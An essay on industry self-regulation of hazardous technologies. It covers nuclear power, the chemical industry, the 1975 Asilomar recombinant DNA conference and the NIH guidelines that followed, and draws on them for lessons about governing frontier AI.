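# Industry Self-Regulation in Nuclear Power and Biotechnology, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

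## Why companies write safety rules, and what it means to hold them to account

Industry self-regulation means members of an industry or profession write and apply their own rules. In Britain, for example, doctors, advertisers and newspapers answer to bodies that their own trades wholly or partly run. The practice raises harder questions when a technology is hazardous, because an accident can injure people who never bought anything from the firm or agreed to the risk.

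People working in nuclear power and biotechnology have three times written safety rules before the state did, or alongside it. In 1975 a group of mainly academic scientists, rather than firms, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In 2009 companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen their orders by a common protocol. These cases are of practical interest now because some of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, plan a common safety body of their own.

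### Regulatory gaps and the role of the state

Self-regulation often begins in a regulatory gap, where no public authority has the power, rules or expertise to control a hazard. The remedy depends on which of these is missing. If a law covers only laboratories that take government money, a privately funded laboratory is exempt however dangerous its work, and only the legislature can change that. In other cases, an agency has the power but has not yet written any rules, because the technology is new and rule-making is slow. An agency may also have the power and the rules but too few staff who can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one.

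The case for industry self-regulation is strongest where expertise is scarce. Bowen (2019) summarises the usual argument that practitioners hold the best information, so they can reach the same public goal at lower cost than a government could. Britain's General Medical Council, which doctors partly run, is based on this reasoning. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the UK government (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), reports that critics have nonetheless faulted the council over conflicts of interest and its handling of problem doctors. Expertise is also little help without legal power, because an industry body cannot command a firm that declines to join.

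The same review uses a scale that runs from schemes in which the state has almost no part to schemes that rest on statute. Under pure self-regulation, the industry writes the rules, checks compliance and punishes breaches by itself. In the middle, the industry body does the daily work, but a backstop regulator, a public authority, can step in with penalties when self-regulation fails. British advertising works roughly this way, with the industry's standards body able to refer cases to Ofcom, the state's communications regulator. Under direct regulation, at the far end, the state writes and enforces the rules. Lawyers often call this "command-and-control", and *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, by Coglianese and Mendelson, treats self-regulation as one of the alternatives to it.

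### Why rivals might restrain one another

Firms that compete for customers can still share a reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell as well. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) explains that outsiders can rarely tell a careful chemical firm from a careless one, so they blame the whole industry, and any firm can damage the reputation they all share. In 1989 the US chemical trade association responded to the industry's poor public image with Responsible Care, a voluntary code of safety and environmental practice.

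Fear of legislation is a second motive. A study of the European paper and PVC industries, reviewed by McEntaggart and colleagues, found that the prospect of government action affected the strictness of an industry's own rules more than damaging publicity did. In a laboratory experiment, the threat of punishment alone improved self-regulation. But among US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act, close surveillance was associated with better performance on self-regulatory commitments, while explicit threats were not. An explicit threat also failed with British pub companies. The government told them to treat their tenants better, set a deadline, gave them another chance when they missed it, and imposed a statutory code in 2016. A threat seems to work only if someone is monitoring the companies, and perhaps only if earlier threats have been carried out.

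The third motive is avoiding liability to victims. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of what it owns. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that compulsory insurance can restore the missing incentive. The firm pays a yearly premium for the risk of a remote disaster, and the premium falls if the firm takes more care. This works only where the insurer can observe that care and price it. Insurance also gives a firm less reason to avoid losses, because someone else pays for them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the point about judgment-proof firms is standard, and the paper cites evidence for it from environmental liability.

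### A worked example of free riding

None of these motives guarantees restraint. Suppose that five firms run the same kind of hazardous plant. A safety programme costs a firm $10 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 1%. An accident at any one plant costs each of the five firms $200 million, because customers leave and the government closes plants for inspection. (The figures are invented, and the sums simply add the five firms' chances together.)

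If all five firms run the programme, the chance of an accident somewhere is 5%. Each firm spends $10 million on the programme and has an expected accident loss of another $10 million, for a total of $20 million. If one firm drops the programme, it saves $10 million, but the chance of an accident rises by three percentage points, which adds $6 million (3% of $200 million) to every firm's expected loss. The firm that dropped out is $4 million better off, while each of the other four is $6 million worse off.

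| Firms running the programme | Yearly cost to a firm that runs it | Yearly cost to a firm that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Five | $20 million | – |
| Four | $26 million | $16 million |
| One | $44 million | $34 million |
| None | – | $40 million |

A firm saves $4 million by skipping the programme, whatever the others do. If it is the only firm still running the programme, it pays $44 million and would pay $40 million if it stopped. So all five skip it, and each pays twice what it would have paid if all five had run it. A firm that benefits from the industry's good name without paying for the safety that earns it is called a free rider.

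A firm does better to run the programme once the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $4 million. If inspectors catch a firm without the programme half the time, a $10 million fine costs the free rider $5 million on average, which is enough. If they catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 million.

An insurance surcharge can also make skipping the programme unprofitable. Suppose an accident also does $300 million of damage to the neighbours. A firm able to pay would count 3% of that, or $9 million, as a further cost of skipping, and would keep the programme. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying in full ignores most of that $9 million. If the law makes the firm insure against its neighbours' losses, an insurer that can see whether the programme is running will charge about $9 million a year more for a plant without it. Skipping then leaves the firm $5 million worse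 off.

Real firms also differ in size. If one of the five had $400 million to lose and faced the same programme cost, dropping the programme would add $12 million to its expected loss, so it would keep the programme even if no other firm did. Lenox describes something similar in the chemical industry, where a few larger and cleaner firms joined Responsible Care while those that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals.

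In practice, it is hard to settle who should impose the penalty. A trade association can punish only its members, and a firm facing a fine can resign. US antitrust law narrows the options further. One reason for such limits is that firms can use self-regulation to restrain trade at consumers' expense, as Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances where industry self-regulation is likely to be most* (2019) warns. Yet the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing the minority that free-ride. This is the main argument for a backstop regulator, which can still penalize a firm after it leaves the association.

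### Whether peer pressure can replace penalties

For its first decade, Responsible Care let firms monitor themselves and expelled none of them. Lenox reports, from work with Andrew King, that dirtier firms tended to join. Members cut their toxic emissions no faster than comparable non-members, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. Membership apparently helped protect poor performers, for instance as evidence of diligence in court, so there were free riders among the members as well as outside the scheme.

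Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, are more hopeful. They argue that self-regulation can be an effective and efficient form of social control, at least in some contexts. They think economists have missed this because they study individuals rather than groups, and that regulatory theorists have dismissed it too early. Their account covers the industry association, which stands between the firm and the state, and what they call industrial morality, roughly a trade's shared sense of right conduct. It also covers how companies build responsibility into their own organisation, outside pressure on the industry, and the roles of the state and third parties. On this view, a plant manager may keep up a safety programme partly because other managers would think badly of one who let it lapse, a motive the $4 million calculation leaves out.

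Rees's earlier history of INPO is the best evidence on this side. He found that private praise and shaming among the utilities raised their performance. The nuclear and chemical findings conflict less than they first seem to. McEntaggart and colleagues report that Coglianese and Mendelson find self-regulation works best where firms are few, similar and closely connected, and where one firm's failure is likely to hurt them all. Nuclear utilities fit this description far better than chemical companies, which range from giants to small specialists. Gunningham and Rees also include the state and outside parties in their theory, so they do not claim that peers can manage alone.

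### Four questions about accountability

A firm may behave well for years without being accountable to anyone. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to judge the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. To tell whether a self-regulating industry is accountable in this sense, we can ask four questions: who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who sees the results, and what happens to a firm that fails.

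Rules that firms write for themselves tend to be mild. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a Canadian programme in which industry co-sponsorship left parts of the design too lenient to be credible, and studies from several countries that found weak industry standards for marketing food and alcohol. One argument for mild rules is that more firms will accept them, and a small improvement by many firms can be worth more than a large one by a few. This argument suits ordinary pollution better than rare disasters, where one badly run plant can undo the work of all the others.

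Outside inspectors are not always strict. Research in the same review finds that they are more lenient when the firm they inspect pays them directly, when they face more competition, and when they have known the firm for a long time. Responsible Care eventually made outside certification compulsory, and a later study found no significant fall in accidents.

Publishing results helps, though perhaps more by informing regulators than the public. Since 1986 US law has required many businesses to report their toxic releases to a public register. The most detailed study that McEntaggart and colleagues discuss concluded that the register improved performance, but the public took little interest in it. Regulators were the main readers, and they used the figures to decide where to enforce. Publicity can also skew effort towards whatever outsiders notice. Firms in one voluntary environmental programme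 reduced their air pollution somewhat but did not significantly reduce their water pollution, possibly because fewer people see what goes into the water.

Finally, a self-regulatory body may have penalties that it never imposes. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation, which newspapers set up to regulate themselves, could fine a member up to £1 million, but by 2019 it had never fined anyone. Expulsion is also a weak sanction unless the firm needs its membership, for instance because an insurer or a large customer requires it.

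## The pause on gene splicing and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, using enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and rejoin the ends. They could attach a piece of animal or viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the foreign piece too, so a laboratory could make as many copies of a gene as it needed.

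Most biologists wanted the technique to find out how animal genes work, but it also had commercial uses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a 1969 proposal by Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, to use bacteria to make human hormones.

### The tumour-virus experiment

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters. His group linked SV40's DNA to a bacterial plasmid, and he hoped to put the result into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined him in December 1970, planned to put the viral genes into *Escherichia coli* instead. *E. coli* is the standard laboratory bacterium, and strains of it live in the human gut.

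In June 1971 Mertz described her plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. It alarmed her teacher, the virologist Robert Pollack, who feared that if bacteria carrying tumour genes escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread from person to person and cause cancer. Pollack telephoned Berg. According to the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg at first found the complaint outrageous, then discussed it with friends and colleagues, who also had doubts. There were no hard data on the risk. Berg would have taken it himself, but he doubted he had the right to take it for the people who worked around him. He stopped the experiment in December 1971.

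Berg's restraint was enough while almost nobody else could do the work. His method needed six enzymes, which probably no other laboratory had. Mertz then found a way to do it with two. Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes* that in 1973 he, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues reported splicing together segments of two plasmids and putting the composite into *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then cloned frog DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. Many laboratories could now make the kind of organism that Berg had decided not to make.

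### Two public letters

In June 1973 biologists heard about the new technique at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, which some 140 people attended, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The attendees voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They suggested a study committee that could recommend guidelines if necessary. The Academy set one up, with Berg as chairman.

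The committee published its own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in July 1974. Its eleven signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

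Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that it did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless that combination already existed in nature. Type 2 covered joining DNA from tumour viruses or any other animal virus to DNA that copies itself. Mertz's experiment would have been type 2.

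The signatories asked colleagues to weigh experiments with DNA from animal cells carefully, because many such cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop these experiments. The moratorium therefore covered only some recombinant DNA research. Even Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts only three types of delayed experiment, one more than the letter lists.

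Grace also quotes David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who signed the letter. He recalled that the committee thought the case against types 1 and 2 was obvious, but feared that a strong position on animal DNA would make the whole letter harder to accept. The scope of the pause thus depended partly on what other scientists would tolerate, just as a trade association may keep its code mild to attract members.

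The signatories also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

### Whether scientists kept the moratorium

Grace concludes that everyone observed the moratorium, even though many disliked it. She relies on two later statements by Berg, one written with Maxine Singer. Berg and Singer had both led the effort. Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and the letter carried no penalties, so the record shows only that no breach became widely known.

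Full compliance is still plausible. The field was small, its members knew a good deal about one another's projects, and a scientist would presumably have struggled to publish a forbidden experiment. The pause also lasted only seven months and applied to only some recombinant DNA work. But James Watson, who signed the letter and soon changed his mind, recalled waiting about two years to do the experiments he wanted, first under the moratorium and then under the rules that followed.

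Commercial plans went ahead during the moratorium. In November 1974, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique. Yi reports that Berg knew of the effort, and that criticism from Stanford's biochemists forced the university and Cohen to justify it. Stanford argued that a patent would help control the technique and keep its use safe. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and notes that researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, later broke the rules that came out of Asilomar.

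### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from research, government and industrial institutions in the United States, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the general and scientific press.

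These totals do not count lawyers or company researchers separately, but few of either seem to have attended. Berg told Grace that a few corporate people came, and that Eli Lilly, the leading producer of insulin, was among the companies. He also remembered about 15 journalists, six fewer than the official count, so his memories, four decades old, warrant some caution. Lawyers and ethicists spoke in a single evening session. One of them, the law professor Roger Dworkin, attended because he had written to Berg asking to speak.

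Berg, Baltimore, Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin organised the meeting. They invited people the session chairs had picked, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its possible hazards. None of these categories covered the general public. Many of the people judging the risk also wanted to do the experiments. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, objected that the health sciences had little representation and environmental interests had none.

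Four of the five subject areas were scientific, and the last was "ethical and legal concerns". At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of the technique's use in genetic engineering or weapons. He later told Grace that the scientists felt unqualified to answer moral questions for everyone else. Berg said that they had no control over germ warfare. A working group on plasmids nevertheless wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest hazard of all and called for a treaty to ban them. After the conference, Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the existing convention on biological weapons covered such work.

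Outsiders could see part of the process. Journalists could ask questions and join the evening conversations if they published nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers also taped the sessions, but they had promised participants that the tapes were only for the archive and proposed that the Academy forbid anyone to copy or distribute them.

### How the draft survived

After three days of argument, Berg saw no consensus. Some participants objected on principle to any limit on research. Others thought their own experiments were safe and their colleagues' were dangerous, which Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked on afterwards.

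The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Dworkin explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if recombinant DNA research hurt anyone, and that US workplace safety law covered laboratories, so government inspectors could arrive without warning and impose penalties. He recalled that a legal audience would have found this elementary, but it shocked the scientists. Berg told Grace that the session changed the outcome dramatically, because people who had been ready to carry on as before now felt they had to recommend something. Robert Sinsheimer, another participant, was disappointed that his colleagues seemed more worried about lawsuits than about the people they might harm.

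Liability was probably not the only reason opinion shifted. Brenner warned repeatedly that if the scientists did nothing, the government would step in. He also promoted the idea of building bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. Berg said in another interview that this idea changed many people's minds, because it offered a way to resume the experiments with much less risk. All this testimony is retrospective, so we cannot tell from it how much each influence mattered.

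That night the organisers wrote a provisional statement. They expected the participants to reject it, so they decided not to allow a vote and to present the text as their own advice to the Academy. The next day Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a vote anyway, and Berg gave way. The participants voted on the statement section by section, by show of hands. According to an observer whom Krimsky quotes, no more than five or six people ever opposed the organisers. Cohen, who voted against them at the end, remembered only Watson and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, voting with him.

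Participants may have agreed less than the size of the majority suggests. Cohen said people with contrary views were afraid to speak. Members of the plasmid group complained that the organisers had ignored much of their work and put the strictest limits on people who studied microbes. When the group asked to publish its own report in full, the organisers refused because it might look like a minority report.

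The organisers also rewrote the statement after the vote, taking account of written comments, and Sinsheimer thought the final version differed in important ways from the one he had voted on. Berg and colleagues explain that they dropped the draft's fifth section, which participants had never discussed and which suited mainly US institutions. They attached to their report an outline of how compliance could be monitored, but the published statement had no such scheme, and the assembly had not decided who would check that the agreed precautions were followed.

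### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) bases its rules on two principles: containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means using laboratory barriers or weakened host organisms to keep recombinant DNA from spreading outside the laboratory. The statement sets out four levels of containment.

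| Level | Experiments it suits | Main laboratory barriers | Bacteria and plasmids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and probably slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should not be much more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
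| Moderate | Could produce a serious cause of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, cabinets for transfers, filters on vacuum lines, low air pressure to keep air flowing inwards | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Could cause severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested and unable to spread beyond the laboratory |

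If Mertz had revived her experiment in March 1975, she would first have checked the statement's list of experiments that were still deferred. These used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than 10 litres of a culture able to make harmful products. A small culture containing SV40 genes does not obviously belong on the list, but a separate clause covered animal viruses. It required anyone who joined a virus's DNA to a plasmid and grew it in bacteria to use a moderate-risk laboratory and a strain of bacteria shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Such strains of *E. coli* were still in development, so Mertz would probably have had to wait for one.

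She could have started sooner with a purified piece of SV40 DNA that demonstrably did not turn cells cancerous. She could have grown it in existing bacteria in the same moderate-risk laboratory, then moved to a low-risk laboratory once a safer bacterial strain became available. The rule therefore gave scientists several ways to reduce the risk, including a more secure laboratory, a weaker bacterium and a less dangerous piece of DNA.

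Using a weakened bacterium could make experiments much safer, because an accident then required the bacterium both to escape the laboratory and to survive outside. As an invented example, suppose one bacterium in 1,000 escapes from a room, and one in a million of a disabled strain survives outside. If the two chances are independent, a given bacterium has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing both. In a cruder room that lets out one in ten, the chance is still only one in ten million. A hardy strain that always survived would have a one-in-1,000 chance even in the better room. Berg and colleagues expected real strains to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude", and would have allowed looser physical barriers in return.

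The strains were less disabled than their makers believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that a common method was to remove a gene the bacterium needed to make some nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But wild *E. coli* in guts and sewers make that nutrient. When Church and his colleagues broke open wild bacteria near the disabled ones, the disabled ones survived on the contents.

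The rule also relied on scientists to estimate risks they admitted they could not measure. Investigators had to decide whether their own experiments needed more protection than the statement suggested, although people at the meeting tended to see danger in other people's work but not in their own. The statement was meant to allow for uncertainty about the risks by setting strict standards at first and relaxing them as evidence came in.

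Even sound precautions might not have prevented the worst case. Grace imagines laboratories that leak about once a month, and precautions that halve the number of leaks. These precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if the organism destroyed civilisation at its first escape. Grace doubts the evidence can show whether the scientists would have stopped the research altogether if it had looked that dangerous.

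### The dispute over the narrow agenda

Berg argued that Asilomar showed scientists could govern themselves. The people with most to gain from the research had drawn attention to its dangers, paused some of it and accepted strict rules. In his view, this won the public's trust and kept Congress from passing a restrictive law. The NIH based its 1976 guidelines on the conference's recommendations, and officials could relax guidelines more easily than a statute. Berg also credited the new rules with improving laboratory habits. Before the rules, biochemists had horrified experienced microbiologists by pouring live cultures down the drain.

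Grace's study supports much of this. The scientists did pause and reach an agreement, and Congress passed no law. But the feared organisms never appeared in what Berg estimated in 2004 to be hundreds of millions of experiments, so the precautions never faced a real test. Berg also gave a less flattering reason for the absence of a law. He said in an interview that members of Congress considered banning the research after Asilomar, but that the founding of Genentech, a company set up to exploit the technique, and its first sale of shares changed their minds.

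Yi names Krimsky, Hurlbut, Weiner and Botelho among the scholars who fault the Asilomar meeting for its technical approach to risk and for excluding other people whom the technology might affect. If experts treat safety as a matter of containment, they also decide which public worries deserve an answer. Proof that a bacterium cannot escape does not address fears of eugenics or of companies owning living things. Scientists had raised such concerns well before the meeting. Ethan Signer, who taught Mertz at MIT, wanted a public discussion of "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied".

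Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to science. They said later attempts to settle disputes over embryonic stem cells in the same way failed because people disagreed about religion and ethics. This is a fair defence of the meeting as a way to write laboratory rules, but it does not show that the only meeting should have been one of scientists, or that other questions could wait.

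Berg and Singer also argued that wider applications were too speculative in 1975. That was reasonable for the genetic engineering of people, but less so for commercial uses. Stanford had filed for its patent three months before the conference, Eli Lilly had sent someone to attend, and insulin from recombinant DNA entered human trials in 1980. Berg later came close to the critics' view. In 2008 he advised publicly funded scientists to agree with the wider public on regulation as early as possible, because "it will simply be too late" once company scientists dominate a field.

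## Federal guidelines that did not bind companies, 1976–2019

The scientists at Asilomar agreed on precautions but did not decide who would enforce them. Enforcement fell to the NIH, which in October 1974 had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that Berg's group had asked for. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the committee adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules as soon as the conference ended. It then spent most of 1975 turning the draft into a detailed code.

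They finished in December, then learned that Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's new director, wanted a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that many people resented this, but he saw no other way to lower the tension and prepare to defend his decision. He held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June. By then, he writes, scientists were ceasing to feel bound by the Asilomar agreement. Peer restraint had weakened within sixteen months of the conference, even in a small field.

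### How the guidelines worked

The guidelines set four grades of laboratory, from P1 to P4, and separate grades for how weak the host bacteria had to be. They also prohibited some experiments. A scientist could use a new plasmid only after the NIH director had certified it.

The scientist in charge of an experiment was responsible for its containment, and a small NIH office interpreted the rules. For riskier experiments, the institution had to describe the work to the NIH and certify that it complied with the rules. Each institution had its own biosafety committee, but these had little influence at first because scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their plans. The advisory committee recommended changes to the rules, and the NIH director decided on them.

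The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress, found weaknesses in both local and federal oversight. A local committee might consist mostly of the scientist's colleagues, who could overlook a breach. The NIH existed to promote biomedical research, and its director stated in 1980 that it must avoid the role of regulator. The original advisory committee had an expert on gut bacteria but none on epidemics, infectious diseases, plants or workplace health.

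### Why the NIH could not punish a company

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could punish a breach of its guidelines only by restricting or ending a laboratory's funding, so it had no penalty for companies without NIH funding. It therefore applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and said only that it expected others to adopt them (NIH, 1976).

Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded, but the rules still did not cover privately funded work. An interagency committee considered whether existing laws could cover it, including statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances and the transport of hazardous materials. In 1977 the committee concluded that no statute or combination of statutes would clearly reach all the research, and that companies could challenge a broad reading in court. Government lawyers thought a presidential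 order could not fill the gap either. The government had rules and some expertise, but it needed new legislation to apply the rules to companies.

### The Cambridge ordinance

A city could legislate for everyone within its limits. In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. *Current Opinion*, from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, reports that the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that extensions added four more months.

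The council also appointed a review board of residents. Cambridge Day counts seven members, none with experience in biology research, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* counts eight. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. In December it agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with some extra safeguards.

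The Cambridge city council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none on 7 February. Even Vellucci voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiment that the guidelines permitted and required laboratories to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. A new city committee could visit laboratories and had to give laboratory staff a way to report violations. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. A rich company could have afforded that, but the city could also close a laboratory, which was a stronger threat.

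Critics of Asilomar had complained that scientists kept the public out. The Cambridge board showed that lay people could judge a technical risk without banning the research, although its task, like Asilomar's, was to assess safety, not to decide who should control genetic engineering. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980), and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for a city biosafety committee.

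### Why Congress passed no law

Officials in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York held their own hearings, and scientists began to fear that every town would set different rules. Fredrickson counts twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977–78. Their proposals ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress. Committees approved two major bills, Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 and the House bill H.R. 11192, but neither came to a vote of the full chamber.

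One obstacle to a law was disagreement among its supporters. Some thought federal standards should override stricter local ones, and others fiercely opposed this. Harvard, after its trouble with Cambridge, wanted federal control. Scientists also campaigned against the bills, though Fredrickson writes that they were largely indifferent until early 1977, when the NIH invited leading scientists to read the proposed penalties and protesters disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences. Scientific societies then appealed to Congress, and Yi notes that Stanley Cohen was heavily involved in opposing legislation. Support for a law fell steadily over the next two years.

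The dates only partly support Berg's recollection that Genentech's founding and first sale of shares changed minds in Congress. Genentech was founded in 1976 but did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, two years after the main bills had lapsed. The sale might have affected a milder bill, S. 2234, introduced in January 1980. That bill would only have required companies and others not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. Congress took no action on it.

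### Voluntary compliance and trade secrets

The NIH invited companies to follow the guidelines voluntarily. Companies could register work with their own biosafety committees and send projects to the NIH for review. Many did, and the guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance eighteen years after they first appeared (Federal Register, 1994).

Manufacturing was the hardest activity to fit into the guidelines. They limited cultures to 10 litres, far too little for commercial production, so a manufacturer had to apply for an exemption and attach the registration papers it had filed with its biosafety committee. NIH staff might inspect the plant, but only to gather information for updating their advice on containment. Until January 1981, the advisory committee had no expert on fermentation, the process companies use to grow bacteria in bulk.

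Companies also worried that competitors would see what they submitted. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, exempted trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (Whale, 1977) called such safeguards illusory, citing a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who said that about 90% of requests for its documents came from companies engaged in industrial espionage. Fredrickson acknowledged that the NIH had limited ability to protect company data. Companies might submit nothing without secrecy, but secrecy kept outsiders from judging what the NIH had approved.

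Patents offered some leverage over companies. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes an offer to publish a patent up to six months early if an inventor doing recombinant DNA research certified compliance with the guidelines. The inventor could skip any requirement that would mean losing proprietary rights. Cohen said in 1976 that Stanford would require companies licensing its patent to follow the guidelines. A licence condition can bind a company that has no research grant, but only works if the university checks compliance and is willing to lose licensing income.

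| | Laboratories with NIH funding | Companies complying voluntarily | Any laboratory in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | NIH, advised mainly by scientists | NIH, advised mainly by scientists | NIH and the city council |
| Who checked | The institution's committee, with some NIH review | The company's committee, with NIH review if the company asked | The institution's committee and the city's |
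| Penalty | Loss of funding | None | $200 a day, and possible closure |

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had broken the guidelines. But the NIH had no right to search for violations, and companies chose what to submit, so the absence of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance.

### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

A case at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested the rules where the NIH did have power. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a plasmid called pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. UCSF heard about the approval by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had been in the United States for six months, apparently thought this approval was enough and used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene.

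Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. Yi reports that the UCSF scientists kept working with the bacteria and showed that one colony contained the insulin gene. On 19 March, after his department head had spoken to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with another plasmid, which was certified on 18 April. The laboratory's leaders announced their success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach. Some people later doubted that the team could have done the published experiment in the roughly three weeks available.

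The public learned of the breach on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in the journal *Science*. The Senate held hearings, but investigations by UCSF and the NIH led to no further action. In a patent case in the 1990s, however, a federal judge relied on facts that neither investigation had uncovered. The university was still appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote, so the adequacy of those investigations remained in dispute. Cook-Deegan adds that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid that replaced it.

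At Harvard, by contrast, Charles Thomas, an open critic of the guidelines, had his grants for recombinant DNA work frozen for five months after an environmental group found that the NIH had no document covering his experiments. Investigators concluded that he had broken none of the safety rules. In each case, an outsider had to expose the problem, and the penalty bore little relation to the conduct.

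The NIH could impose a serious penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He resigned as head of his department, had several grants cut short and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to certain funding applications. His more serious offence, though, was breaking the rules that protect human subjects.

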